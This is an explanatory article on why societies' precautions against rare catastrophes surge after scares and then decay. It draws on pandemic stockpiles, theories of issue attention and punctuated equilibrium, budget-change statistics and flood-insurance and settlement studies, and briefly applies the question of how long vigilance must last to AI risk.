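# Complacency and cycles of panic and neglect in the long-term management of catastrophic risk

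## What is the cycle of panic and neglect?

The cycle of panic and neglect is a pattern in which a society's effort against a rare and severe danger surges after a scare and collapses before the danger has gone. California went through one such cycle between 2006 and 2020. In 2006, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger responded to a threat from bird flu by ordering a build-up of pandemic preparedness that included three mobile hospitals. His successor, Jerry Brown, ended the programme in 2011. When COVID-19 struck, the state released 21 million N95 masks, some past their expiry date, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu*. The reporter Lance Williams told the Center for Public Integrity that the reserve had cost more than $200 million to set up and that the cuts saved about $5.8 million a year in upkeep.

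A precaution that costs money every year and has never been used is easy to cut, even for sensible officials. California had a $26 billion deficit to close and had never used its mobile hospitals. While officials were deciding whether to keep them, California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals* noted that no catastrophe since the purchase had required them.

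### The phrase and its relatives

The phrase caught on in 2017. That spring Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, told an audience in Oxford that the response to pandemics always runs "panic, neglect, panic, neglect". His example was the Bank's own emergency fund for outbreaks, which had 15 donors when he first proposed it, after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, and two by the end, according to Devex's *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*. In May the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, a panel the Bank had set up under the former banker Peter Sands, used the phrase in the title of its report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017). The report describes "throwing money and resources at the problem when a serious outbreak occurs", then failing to fund preparedness once the headlines move on.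 Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* credits Sands with coining the phrase, and Richter and Zürcher (2021), in *Epidemisches Versagen*, credit the panel, but Kim had used the words in public before the panel reported.

Officials have repeated the phrase ever since. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international watchdog, used it in September 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen*, 2019). *Ending the Cycle of Crisis and Complacency in U.S. Global Health Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, has a similar phrase in its title. The phrase still seems to be in use after the pandemic: Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues write in *Responding to Pandemic Risk* that the cycle persists after COVID-19. The pattern also appears outside disease. The American Geophysical Union (2011)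 reported on a talk by Donald Wilhite, a drought researcher, who described a "hydro-illogical cycle" in which awareness grows into panic as a drought deepens and apathy returns with the rain.

Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porreca described nearly the same pattern in 2016 and called it the fear-apathy cycle. Their term emphasizes psychology, while "panic and neglect" mostly describes changes in funding. Ashley Fox, a health-policy scholar, explained the psychological mechanism in the first months of COVID-19. Early in an outbreak, nobody knows how deadly the new disease is or how easily it spreads. Because people can't estimate the probability of the worst case, they fall back on mental shortcuts. One is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Another is probability neglect, which in this account means badly misjudging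 the chance of the worst case, in either direction. As a result, people either deny the threat or overreact to it. Once the outbreak passes, memories fade and the investment proves short-lived.

On this account, an earlier scare can feed the apathy. Health authorities quickly contained SARS, a deadly coronavirus, in 2003, and the 2009 flu pandemic looked mild to governments. So when Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, governments and agencies thought of outbreaks that had fizzled, and they held back until the epidemic was out of control. Price-Smith and Porreca also consider the fear itself a failure, since it can spread from person to person and produce draconian measures. Staying permanently frightened would therefore end the cycle without protecting a society well.

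Richter and Zürcher propose adding two phases to the cycle. A phase of arrogance or denial comes before the panic, when leaders insist that everything is under control, and a phase of analysis and self-criticism comes after it, when commissions write reports. They base this hypothesis on two cases, Ebola and COVID-19, so the cycle is better read as a common tendency than as a law with a fixed period. Some countries do not follow it. South Korea's outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, led to a list of 48 reforms in 2015. Witek and Schwartz (2022) found in *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* that vigilance there was still high when COVID-19 arrived, though only five years had passed.

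### Four things that fade separately

"Effort" covers several things that decay at different speeds. The most visible is public attention, which depends on salience, or how readily a danger comes to mind for a person, a public or a government. The 1918 influenza killed about half as many New Zealanders as the First World War did, yet the country pays the pandemic little attention today, as the global-health specialist Kumanan Rasanathan remarked at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Lessons Learned from a Century of Outbreaks* (2019). But the reviews that followed the pandemic helped bring about the Health Act of 1920, and a statute stays in force even if nobody remembers why parliament passed it.

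Governments must decide on funding every year, but a law stays in force until they repeal it. In California, state law has required hospitals since 2020 to keep a three-month supply of protective equipment, while the state weighs funding for its own stockpile against other spending in each budget.

An organisation's practices can decay while it still looks healthy. After SARS killed 44 people in Toronto, Canada founded a Public Health Agency to anticipate such threats. The agency survived, but a change in the law turned its chief doctor from a deputy head who controlled staff and budget into a scientific adviser, and late in 2018 its outbreak-warning unit was told to concentrate on domestic matters.

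Private precautions are those that households and firms take for themselves, such as wearing masks, storing supplies or buying insurance. They can outlast official efforts when they have some everyday use. Witek and Schwartz attribute South Koreans' readiness to wear masks in 2020 partly to painful memories of MERS and partly to years of wearing them against air pollution and even as fashion.

Distinguishing the four helps with a disagreement among policy scholars. Theories of agenda change predict that reforms after a disaster will last, because they create new institutions. The theory of "atrophy of vigilance" predicts that precautions in hazardous systems will start to relax within one or two years if nothing further happens, and that the decay will be well advanced within a decade. Canada fits both theories, because the institution lasted but much of the vigilance inside it faded.

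### Complacency and sensible cuts

Precaution should fall when a danger shrinks. Complacency is a fall in precaution larger than the evidence about the danger justifies. This definition doesn't depend on how people feel, so a government can be complacent even while all its officials are still afraid of flu.

After COVID-19, California cut funding for its stockpile of protective equipment by a third. Its emergency supplies, which once filled 52 football fields, filled about twelve and a half by November 2024. Emergency buying is meant to stop at some point, and the remaining stock was still much larger than the pre-pandemic stockpile, which would barely have filled two basketball courts. It included 101 million masks, 26 million more than the 90-day supply in the state's own guideline. KFF Health News also reports a more worrying sign of neglect, a planned cut of nearly $40 million over four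 years to the $175 million disaster-stockpile budget. Masks expire, and the first reserve decayed because they were not replaced.

Another legitimate reason to cut funding is that a different danger deserves the money more. Sands made this case at the National Academies workshop. By then, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed more than 500 people, while malaria had killed 20,000 in the country over the same period. It is hard to tell a health minister there that Ebola comes first. Sands proposed paying for things that help against both, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. However, the comparison counts only deaths so far, and much of the worry about outbreaks concerns the rare one that spreads out of control.

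Averages over many years are a fairer way to measure losses from rare events. The World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) cites an estimate that moderately severe to severe pandemics cost the world about $570 billion in an average year, or 0.7% of its income. Low- and middle-income countries that had calculated the cost of preparedness put it at about $1 per person per year. If losses fall in proportion to income, a country with an income of $2,000 a head loses $14 a head in an average year, so spending $1 a head on preparedness pays for itself if it averts a fourteenth of that loss. These numbers come from advocates, and the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness applies the low price only to countries with a reasonably sound health system. Even so, the numbers would have to be badly wrong for spending almost nothing to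 look sensible. *At the End of Every Pandemic* also points out that the threat of pandemics remains after each one ends.

### When prevention works

Successful prevention leaves no visible disaster, so it looks unnecessary and becomes harder to defend. This is called the preparedness paradox. Sands wrote in the preface to the panel's report that sustained funding would be difficult because "the mark of success is that nothing happens".

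SARS, for example, killed nearly 800 people and then stopped. It was a near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not. Fox argues that the memory of SARS and similar outbreaks may have given people false comfort in early 2020, because it left out the work of containing them and the luck that the virus spread less easily. The same error then recurred within weeks. American forecasters had projected 100,000 to 240,000 COVID-19 deaths even with strict social distancing. When a later model lowered the figure to about 60,000, some politicians took this as a reason to reopen early, and the projections rose again to 135,000.

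The paradox is also easy to abuse, because anyone selling a useless precaution can claim that nothing happened because we were prepared. Better evidence comes from places where a precaution stopped. According to Brookings, malaria resurged 75 times across 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s, in most cases after policymakers had withdrawn funding once the disease seemed to be under control. No such record exists for a catastrophe that happens once a century or has never happened.

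### Why quiet is normal

The hazard rate, $h$, is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through one year without the catastrophe is $1-h$. If $h$ stays constant, the chance of getting through $n$ years in a row is $(1-h)^n$, which the table gives.

| Hazard rate per year | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
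| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 8% | 0.6% |

At 1% a year, about three out of four people who spend a 30-year career guarding against the danger will retire without having seen it. Meanwhile the chance of at least one event keeps growing, from 26% over 30 years to 39% over 50 and 63% over a century. It passes one half in year 69. None of this makes a catastrophe "due": after 50 quiet years the chance of one in year 51 is still 1%. (When nobody knows the hazard rate, a quiet run is some evidence that it is low.)

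If precautions have mostly lapsed within a decade of the last scare, and the hazard has a 1% chance of occurring each year, there is about a 90% chance that the next event comes after that decade. At 5% a year, the chance is still about 60%.

If the hazard rate starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the chance that the catastrophe ever happens levels off at about 18%, rather than approaching 100% as it would under a constant rate. Most of the risk falls in the first few decades, and a society that stayed careful for that long could reasonably relax afterwards.

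For artificial intelligence, how long precautions must last depends on which of these cases applies. The danger from advanced AI may end, because people learn to make very capable systems reliably safe and the hazard rate drops towards zero. Vigilance then has to last only until that happens. Or the danger may need to be managed indefinitely, like pandemic flu, because a new system could always go wrong or someone could find a new misuse. Precautions then have to survive quiet stretches of 30 or 50 years, maintained by people who have never seen the kind of disaster they are trying to prevent.

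## Why does attention to a danger surge and then fade?

Attention to a problem can fade even while everyone remembers it. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that people lose interest largely because they learn how much they would have to give up to solve the problem. He had noticed that American concern about pollution was rising much faster than the environment was changing, and he doubted that it would last. Most big domestic problems, he thought, suddenly become prominent, remain so for a short time and then fade from view while still largely unsolved.

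### The issue-attention cycle

Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. Their length varies, but he thought they almost always come in the same order.

1. *The pre-problem stage.* A bad condition exists and may already alarm some experts, but the public hardly notices. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse at this point than later, when people became interested. Often a dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, moves the problem on.
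2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* People are suddenly frightened, and also confident that society can fix the problem soon. Downs traced the confidence to American optimism and to the pressure on politicians to claim that every problem has a solution. It wears off as the price becomes clear.
3. *Realising the cost of significant progress.* A solution would take a lot of money and also sacrifices by large groups, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit them. Smog, for example, comes partly from cars that millions of people want to drive.
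4. *Gradual decline of intense public interest.* Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the thought away, and others get bored. By then a different problem is usually entering its own stage of alarmed discovery, and it has the advantage of being new.
5. *The post-problem stage.* The problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals. It still gets more than it did before the surge, because the agencies and programmes that governments created in the meantime mostly survive.

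Not every major problem goes through the cycle, but those that do generally have three features to some degree. First, only a minority suffers from the problem, usually less than 15% of the population in Downs's examples, which included poverty and crime. Second, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from whatever causes it. Third, the problem is not exciting, or has stopped being exciting, as when television no longer showed riots every night.

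Rare catastrophes fit some items on this list better than others. The next pandemic has even fewer sufferers than poverty does, because it hasn't hurt anyone yet. It is harder to find a powerful group that benefits from the causes of pandemics, though many people benefit from the air travel that spreads new diseases, and every taxpayer saves a little when the government closes a stockpile. A later section applies the list to AI.

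Downs's account also differs from Ashley Fox's account of pandemics, in which investment falls as memories fade. Reminders of the last disaster, such as anniversaries and museums, should help if the problem is forgetting, but they may do little if people turned away because they learned how much precautions cost. In that case, a cheaper precaution may do more.

### What a surge leaves behind

Downs based the cycle on his impressions and offered no measurements. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for evidence of it in changes to US federal organisations. Using the official US government manual, they counted 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. They preferred organisations to budgets because a budget can grow without anyone paying attention, for instance when more people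 qualify for a benefit. Setting up an agency takes a deliberate decision and often a law.

Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The 1940s accounted for 61% of the events in defence, and the 1970s for 67% of those in environment. Natural resources had the least pronounced peak, at 29%. Peters and Hogwood compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Public concern and organisational activity peaked in the same decade in seven of the twelve areas they could match, and public concern peaked a decade earlier in four. Organisational activity peaked first only in social welfare. So institutions tend to follow attention, though counting by decades is too coarse to show how closely.

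Across five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs's claim that attention to a problem does not fall all the way back to its original level.

That average is weaker than it looks. The "1930s" in these data cover less than seven years, while the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, so the later periods had more time for events to accumulate. Dividing the published counts by the actual number of years gives mixed results. Activity was more than twice as high after the peak as before it in defence, almost twice as high in welfare and about half as high again in international affairs, but about a fifth lower in transport. Education, the fifth area, peaked in the 1970s, so the data include no later period to compare. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s but is missing from the average, fell by about a third. The Cold War was also a good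 reason for defence activity to stay high after the Second World War.

What happened to government agencies after a surge is better evidence that surges have lasting effects. In the 1930s the Roosevelt administration created many new organisations to deal with commerce, and only 38% of the organisational changes in that area were replacements of one organisation by another. In the 1940s the share was 76%, and in agriculture it reached 82%. The government mostly rebuilt the agencies it had created in a hurry and closed relatively few outright.

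Peters and Hogwood explain why an agency can outlast public attention to a danger. Before a surge, campaigners have to persuade officials that the problem is the government's business. Once an agency exists, nobody has to win that argument again. Its staff could lose their jobs if it closed, and it often has clients who could lose their benefits, so both groups have reason to fight closure long after the public has lost interest.

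An agency that outlasts public attention can still be abolished later. Downs's example of survival was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was still running anti-poverty programmes in 1972, after poverty had faded as a central issue. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished the replacement in 1981.

A count of organisational changes also doesn't measure whether anyone is still alert. The legal change that turned the head of Canada's Public Health Agency from a manager into an adviser would either count as activity or not be counted. An agency that did its job well and quietly for thirty years would add nothing to the total. The safest conclusion is that a surge of attention can leave behind people with a legal mandate, a budget and a reason to defend both, where much less existed before.

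### Long calm and sudden change

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, two other political scientists, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1991), started with a different question: why do the same American institutions leave most policies almost untouched for decades and then overturn one of them in a few years? They borrowed the name of their theory, punctuated equilibrium, from evolutionary biology. In policy, it means long periods of near stability broken by sudden large changes.

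Attention to a danger surges and fades partly because attention is limited. A person can consciously think about only one or a few things at a time, and the same is true of a president or of Congress as a whole. Governments cope by leaving most subjects to small groups of specialists, made up of officials, a few legislators and the interest groups concerned. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) point out in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that thousands of issues can move forward at once this way, as long as the changes are small.

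In the theory, a policy monopoly exists when a single interest dominates such a group. A monopoly needs an institution with authority over the subject and a simple, attractive image that outsiders accept. Cairney (2011) describes in *Punctuated Equilibrium* how insiders keep others away by presenting the subject as dull or technical, or by suggesting that they have solved the main problem and only the details remain.

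Friction then keeps policy from adapting as the world changes. Someone has to notice the new evidence, work out what it means, find a remedy, and get it through rules that give opponents many chances to block it. Weak signals get little or no response, but the unsolved part of the problem remains and pressure to act builds.

Once a subject reaches the top of government, a cascade can follow. News coverage encourages hearings, which produce more news. Politicians who had ignored the subject see a reason to get involved, and most newcomers want change. American crime policy went this way in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime really was rising, but Baumgartner and colleagues put more weight on the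 three kinds of attention rising together, though they don't claim to know which came first. Afterwards the three stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to the specialists.

On this theory, attention to a danger fades because attention is limited, and it can fade without anyone becoming bored or disillusioned. Congress can be as worried about a danger as it was last year and still work on something else this year.

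### American nuclear power

One of the theory's main cases is civilian nuclear power in the United States, where the policy monopoly was unusually complete. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted commercial nuclear power. Until 1975, it was also the federal agency mainly responsible for protecting the public from the hazards (Walker 1997, an official history).

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exceptional control in Congress. It drafted the bill to create a private atomic-power industry, with the commission licensing the companies, according to Time's *What It Proposes*. From 1951, three of its members also sat on the Senate's appropriations committee for atomic matters, which gave it some influence over spending. Power Magazine, a trade publication, calls the arrangement "an atomic autocracy", although the House of Representatives never gave up control of spending in the same way.

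The monopoly's image was just as favourable. Baumgartner and Jones write that Americans in 1955 were convinced nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", and that two decades later they were equally convinced it was dangerous. This summary of a whole country's opinion is sweeping, but the study behind it traced how images of nuclear power changed in decades of media coverage.

While people associated nuclear power with progress and expertise, it was natural to leave it to engineers and their allies in Congress. Once the new image linked it to danger and environmental damage as well, officials responsible for safety and the environment had a claim to be heard. Opponents of a policy monopoly can also look for a friendlier audience in a court, a state government or another committee, which political scientists call venue shopping. The American system has many such venues, so opponents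 who lose in one can try another.

The institutions that oversaw nuclear power changed soon after its public image worsened. In 1975 a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation, and in 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Cairney lists nuclear power, tobacco and pesticides as areas where the old policy community was destroyed or radically altered.

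All this happened before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power. So years of accumulating criticism can produce a surge of concern without a disaster, if critics find a new way to describe the subject and someone with the power to act.

An institution that lasts will preserve its founders' priorities, which may not include caution. The first surge of attention to nuclear power was enthusiastic, and it left behind institutions that shielded the industry from outside scrutiny for about two decades. American pesticide policy had a similar start. In 1957 the Department of Agriculture persuaded others that it could eradicate the fire ant, and the government began spraying almost the entire South from the air. It took about twenty years for the public to link pesticides with cancer and toxic waste.

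### The shape of budget changes

It is easy to pick individual cases that suit a theory. A more systematic test is to measure how much budgets changed across thousands of decisions.

The reasoning, which Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, set out in detail, starts from a government that responds sensibly to evidence. Its officials watch several indicators of a problem, give each a reasonable weight and change the budget in proportion to the total. In simplified form,

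$$B_t - B_{t-1} = w_1 I_1 + w_2 I_2 + \dots + w_k I_k$$

where $B_t$ is the budget in year $t$, each $I$ is an indicator and each $w$ is its weight. The central limit theorem, a basic result in statistics, states that a sum of many independent influences tends towards the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, so long as no single influence dominates. This holds even if the separate influences are not normal themselves. Budget changes should then be mostly moderate, with very few huge ones.

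Officials may focus on one indicator and ignore the others until they no longer can. Jones and Baumgartner call this disproportionate information processing. A government that works this way reacts too little to most news and too much to some of it. The distribution of its annual budget changes should therefore have a tall central peak, from the many years when the budget barely changes, and fat tails, from the few years when it changes sharply.

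Kurtosis measures this. For $n$ budget changes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

The fourth power gives rare, extreme changes a lot of influence on kurtosis. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher value means more of the variation comes from a few extreme cases.

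A made-up example shows how waiting produces a high value. Suppose new evidence about a danger supports the changes in spending in the table's first row, in millions of dollars. One government makes each change when the evidence arrives. Another waits until the shortfall reaches $8 million, then makes it up all at once.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
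| Change the evidence supports | +1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | +3 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Change by the government that waits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its shortfall at the end of the year | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The changes made by the prompt government have a kurtosis of about 2.0, compared with about 8.1 for the government that waits, although both saw the same evidence.

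In year 6 the news was only slightly worse than in years 2 and 4, yet the second government raised spending by $8 million. Of that, $5 million was catching up, though the increase would look like panic to a newspaper reader. The size of a surge therefore doesn't show whether a government has overreacted, and flat spending afterwards isn't necessarily neglect. Judging either requires knowing how far spending had fallen behind the danger beforehand.

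In larger simulations, Jones and Baumgartner generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, none of them normally distributed. When the indicators were weighted equally, their sum had a kurtosis of 2.94, close to the 3 of a bell curve. When one indicator had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, kurtosis rose to 5.65. A separate simulation of friction modeled a government that responded fully only to strong signals and carried forward the unanswered part of weaker ones. With a great deal of friction, normally distributed signals produced responses with a kurtosis of about 371. Without friction, the kurtosis was 3.

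Actual budgets look much more like the uneven simulations than like the bell curve. The American data cover 60 categories of federal programme from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. A typical programme grew by about 4% a year. Compared with a bell curve, far more of the annual changes were very close to that figure, fewer were moderately different from it and more were extremely different. The peak was even taller and the tails even fatter than in the friction simulation, which suggests that friction is not the whole explanation. Jones and Baumgartner suspect that cascades and the limits of human attention explain the rest.

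Researchers have since found the same shape almost everywhere they have looked, including American states, Texas school districts, Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium. In 2009 Jones, Baumgartner and other researchers compared several Western democracies and found it in both presidential and parliamentary systems, so it can't be just a product of the American separation of powers.

### How much the theories explain

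The shape of the distribution of budget changes is well established, but its cause is much less certain. Jones and Baumgartner make the strong claim that fat tails are enough to infer disproportionate information processing, though they concede that they rely on simulations and have no theorem to prove it.

Pooling programmes that differ in volatility can also produce fat tails, even if each programme adjusts smoothly. Suppose that the yearly changes in each of a government's programmes follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2% for half of the programmes and 20% for the other half. The pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 5.9, slightly more than in the simulation of officials fixated on one indicator. Jones and Baumgartner had to pool programmes in this way because a single programme has too few years of data.

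Sudden jumps in attention and spending may also reflect sudden changes in the world. If a war breaks out, a large and sudden increase in defence spending is a proportionate response. One answer is that specific events can explain specific jumps but not the overall pattern, because the combined effects of many events should follow a bell curve. That argument fails when some events dwarf the others, as wars and pandemics do.

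A more convincing reply comes from comparing different stages of policymaking within one government. Baumgartner and colleagues report that newspaper coverage, congressional hearings and the introduction of bills all change more smoothly than laws and budgets do. All of these respond to the same events, so the events alone can't easily explain why the final decisions change more abruptly than the early ones. The pattern makes sense if passing a law is harder than holding a hearing. There is also some evidence that budgets jump less sharply in American states with stronger governors. These findings support friction as an explanation better than inattention, though, because a legislature that followed every development closely could still be deadlocked until a crisis forced a decision.

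Critics can also object that Downs's theory is hard to prove wrong. The stages can last any length of time, a surge can begin after dramatic events or "for other reasons", and interest can revive at any point after it has faded. Peters and Hogwood add that he said the cycle applies to most key domestic problems but also that it does not apply to all major ones. He also left it unclear whether people realise the cost before or after the government acts.

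The timing matters because a public that discovers the cost early may lose interest before any agency exists. If the discovery comes late, the agency is already there to defend itself.

Some of Downs's claims can still be tested. Problems without his three features should hold attention for longer, and the economy, which affects nearly everyone, does seem to. But Downs listed unemployment among the problems that only a minority suffers from, and Cairney counts it among the issues that always stay high on the agenda, which counts slightly against Downs.

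Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that a few programmes will change enormously while most barely change, but it can't predict which programmes will see the large changes, or when. Baumgartner and colleagues accept this limit and expect accurate predictions only for the system as a whole. A government agency would therefore learn little from the theory about whether its own budget was safe next year.

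The two accounts agree that attention is short-lived. They differ on what happens next.

| | Issue-attention cycle | Punctuated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a surge | Usually a dramatic event | A dramatic event, or slow pressure and a new image of the problem |
| Why attention fades | People learn the cost, get bored or find a newer problem | Leaders can deal with only a few issues at a time |
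| What happens to policy afterwards | Programmes mostly survive, often with modest funding | Policy settles at a new level until the next jump |
| How decline comes | Interest ebbs gradually | Large cuts are rare and abrupt |

Punctuated equilibrium is in one way the more comforting theory for someone running a precaution against a rare catastrophe. A programme that gets no attention is unlikely to be cut and may run on the same budget for years. But a fixed budget won't maintain the same protection if the danger grows or stockpiled masks expire, and even that budget can be cut suddenly.

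California seems to have dropped its mobile hospitals because it was short of money, not because flu had become less dangerous. Baumgartner and colleagues expect budget crises to have this effect, because pressure from the top of a government reaches many agencies at once, whereas a single agency's troubles rarely affect the levels above it. If neglect usually begins this way, it is most likely in years when the government runs short of money, however long it has been since the last scare. Pandemic budgets went through several scares and at least one major financial crisis in two decades, which gives some idea of how often such shortages occur.

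## How quickly do people forget a disaster?

People's response to a disaster can fade within three years, a decade or two generations, depending on which precaution is measured. The best evidence comes from floods, because researchers can count insurance policies and map where people build. Neither measure shows directly what people remember, and some of what looks like forgetting has other causes.

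### Flood insurance in the United States

Ordinary American home insurance does not cover flood damage. Homeowners who want flood cover have to buy a separate policy each year from a federal programme, which sets its prices nationally and doesn't charge more after a home has flooded. If people buy more policies after a flood, the most likely reason is that they have changed their minds about the risk.

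*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) compares a record of large floods from 1990 to 2007 with the number of flood insurance policies in each community. The method, an event study, lines communities up by the number of years before or after their own flood and measures each year against the year before the flood. It adjusts for lasting differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. After those adjustments, it assumes that the year in which a flood strikes is random. Purchases showed no trend in the years before a flood, as expected if the assumption holds.

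In the year of the flood, the number of policies per person was 8% higher than the year before, and a year later it was 9% above that same starting level. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the starting level. When the same community flooded again, the same spike and decline followed. In a longer series that starts in 1980 but has less precise information on which places flooded, the peak is similar but the increase takes about 15 years to fade, according to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016).

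A 9% rise is small. If ten homes in every hundred have flood insurance, it adds less than one. Most households probably didn't react, so the decline came from a minority who bought a policy and later dropped it or moved away.

Insurance purchases also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one. The increase was about a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted about six years. Stations in markets with a large flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about such floods as stations elsewhere. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference. People also reacted no more strongly when the flood had hit the county whose flood history most resembled their own, although they should have learned most about their own risk from that flood. They seem to have bought insurance more because floods were on their minds than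 because they had carefully reassessed their risk.

### Forgetting, or moving away

To test what kind of learning could produce this pattern, Gallagher began with a homeowner who remembers everything. After $t$ years with $S$ floods, this homeowner estimates the yearly chance of a flood as

$$\frac{S+\alpha}{t+\alpha+\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent the homeowner's initial guess. As the record grows longer, each new flood matters less. The alternative is a homeowner who gives less weight to older years. Last year counts $\delta$ times as much as this year, the year before $\delta^2$ times as much, and so on, with $\delta$ below 1.

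Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years. Ignoring the initial guess, a homeowner who remembers everything puts the yearly risk at 10%. This estimate rises to 11.8% after a flood in year 51, then falls to 9.8% after ten quiet years. A homeowner with $\delta = 0.9$, whose memory effectively holds about ten years of evidence, also starts at 10%, but the flood raises this estimate to 19%. It falls back to 10% after about six quiet years and to 6.6% after ten, well below the true risk.

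The model with perfect memory fits the insurance data badly, because it predicts too small a jump and too slow a decline. Models in which people discount old floods or rely on the availability heuristic both fit much better, but the data aren't enough to tell them apart.

A community's memory of floods can also fade as newcomers replace residents who lived through them. Gallagher tested a version of the model in which people remember every flood since they arrived but know nothing of earlier ones. With a typical American migration rate of 5.5% a year, this version could often match the data without any discounting of past floods. The direct evidence on newcomers is mixed. Insurance purchases fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed near the higher level in shrinking ones, but counties with high and low rates of in-migration did not differ significantly.

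People who stay put also cut back on insurance, so newcomers can't be the full explanation. David Eckles of the University of Georgia and three colleagues studied about a million policies at a public insurer in Florida between 2002 and 2008, which included two violent hurricane seasons. Homeowners who had suffered large losses chose lower deductibles, meaning more cover, when they renewed. As time passed after the claim, they tended to buy less. In *Study of insurance demand finds errant behavior after disasters*, Melancon quotes Eckles as explaining that with each year without a loss, people come to believe they had overestimated the risk.

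It is less clear whether complacency caused the decline. Flood risk in these communities was roughly constant, so returning to the old level of insurance was a mistake only if that level was too low. Most economists think it was too low. But the federal programme charged most homeowners 30–40% more than their expected losses, so some who dropped their policies may have made a reasonable choice.

### Hurricane Sandy and the three-year rule

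Some people buy flood insurance after a disaster because the US government requires it of many households that receive disaster aid. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, examined purchases along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2010. A hurricane raised purchases by 7.2% the next year, and the effect was gone within three years. Without the policies that aid rules required, the increase was only 1.5%.

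Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, studied flood insurance in New York after Hurricane Sandy struck in October 2012. They compared the official flood zone, where the yearly chance of flooding is at least 1%, with the strip up to 250 metres outside it. Inside the zone, where Sandy flooded 87% of houses, the number of policies rose by about 45% in a year and returned to normal in the fourth year. In the strip, where 32% of houses flooded, policies rose from about 26 per 100 houses to about 43, and were still near that level nine years after the storm, in 2021, when the data end.

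Much of the difference comes from the aid rules. Between 50% and 70% of the increase inside the zone consisted of a cheap group policy that aid recipients had to keep for three years. The rules account for at least that much, because people who took subsidised disaster loans also had to insure, but with ordinary policies. When the group policies ran out, regular cover would have cost the owners much more. Most let their insurance lapse, but not necessarily because they had forgotten the disaster.

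Nobody required the households in the strip to insure. Petkov and Ortega argue that many of them had thought they were safe, learned from Sandy that they weren't, and acted on it for years. People inside the zone already knew that their homes could flood. This suggests that a disaster affects people for longer when it surprises them. Price could instead explain the difference, since low-cost policies were available outside the zone throughout the period.

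Aid rules don't explain all of the rise and fall in insurance purchases. The dry communities in Gallagher's television markets had no disaster declaration of their own, so they had no aid to qualify for, yet their purchases rose and fell too. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) looked only at places where insurance is voluntary. It found that take-up rose by 7% in the year after a disaster declaration and was back to normal after five years. The effect was substantially larger if there had also been a flood the year before.

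### Nine centuries of Czech settlements

People have to renew insurance every year, but they choose a village's site only once. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) studied 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries in and around the region of the Vltava, a Czech river. Seven extreme floods struck in that time. The researchers measured each new settlement's height above the nearest watercourse, then compared settlements founded in the 25 years before each flood with those founded in the generations after it.

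In the first generation after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground. In the second generation, they built new settlements at about the same height as before the flood, and the height showed no significant trend in the third and fourth. Fanta and colleagues conclude that memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and that stories passed down by word of mouth are too weak to replace them.

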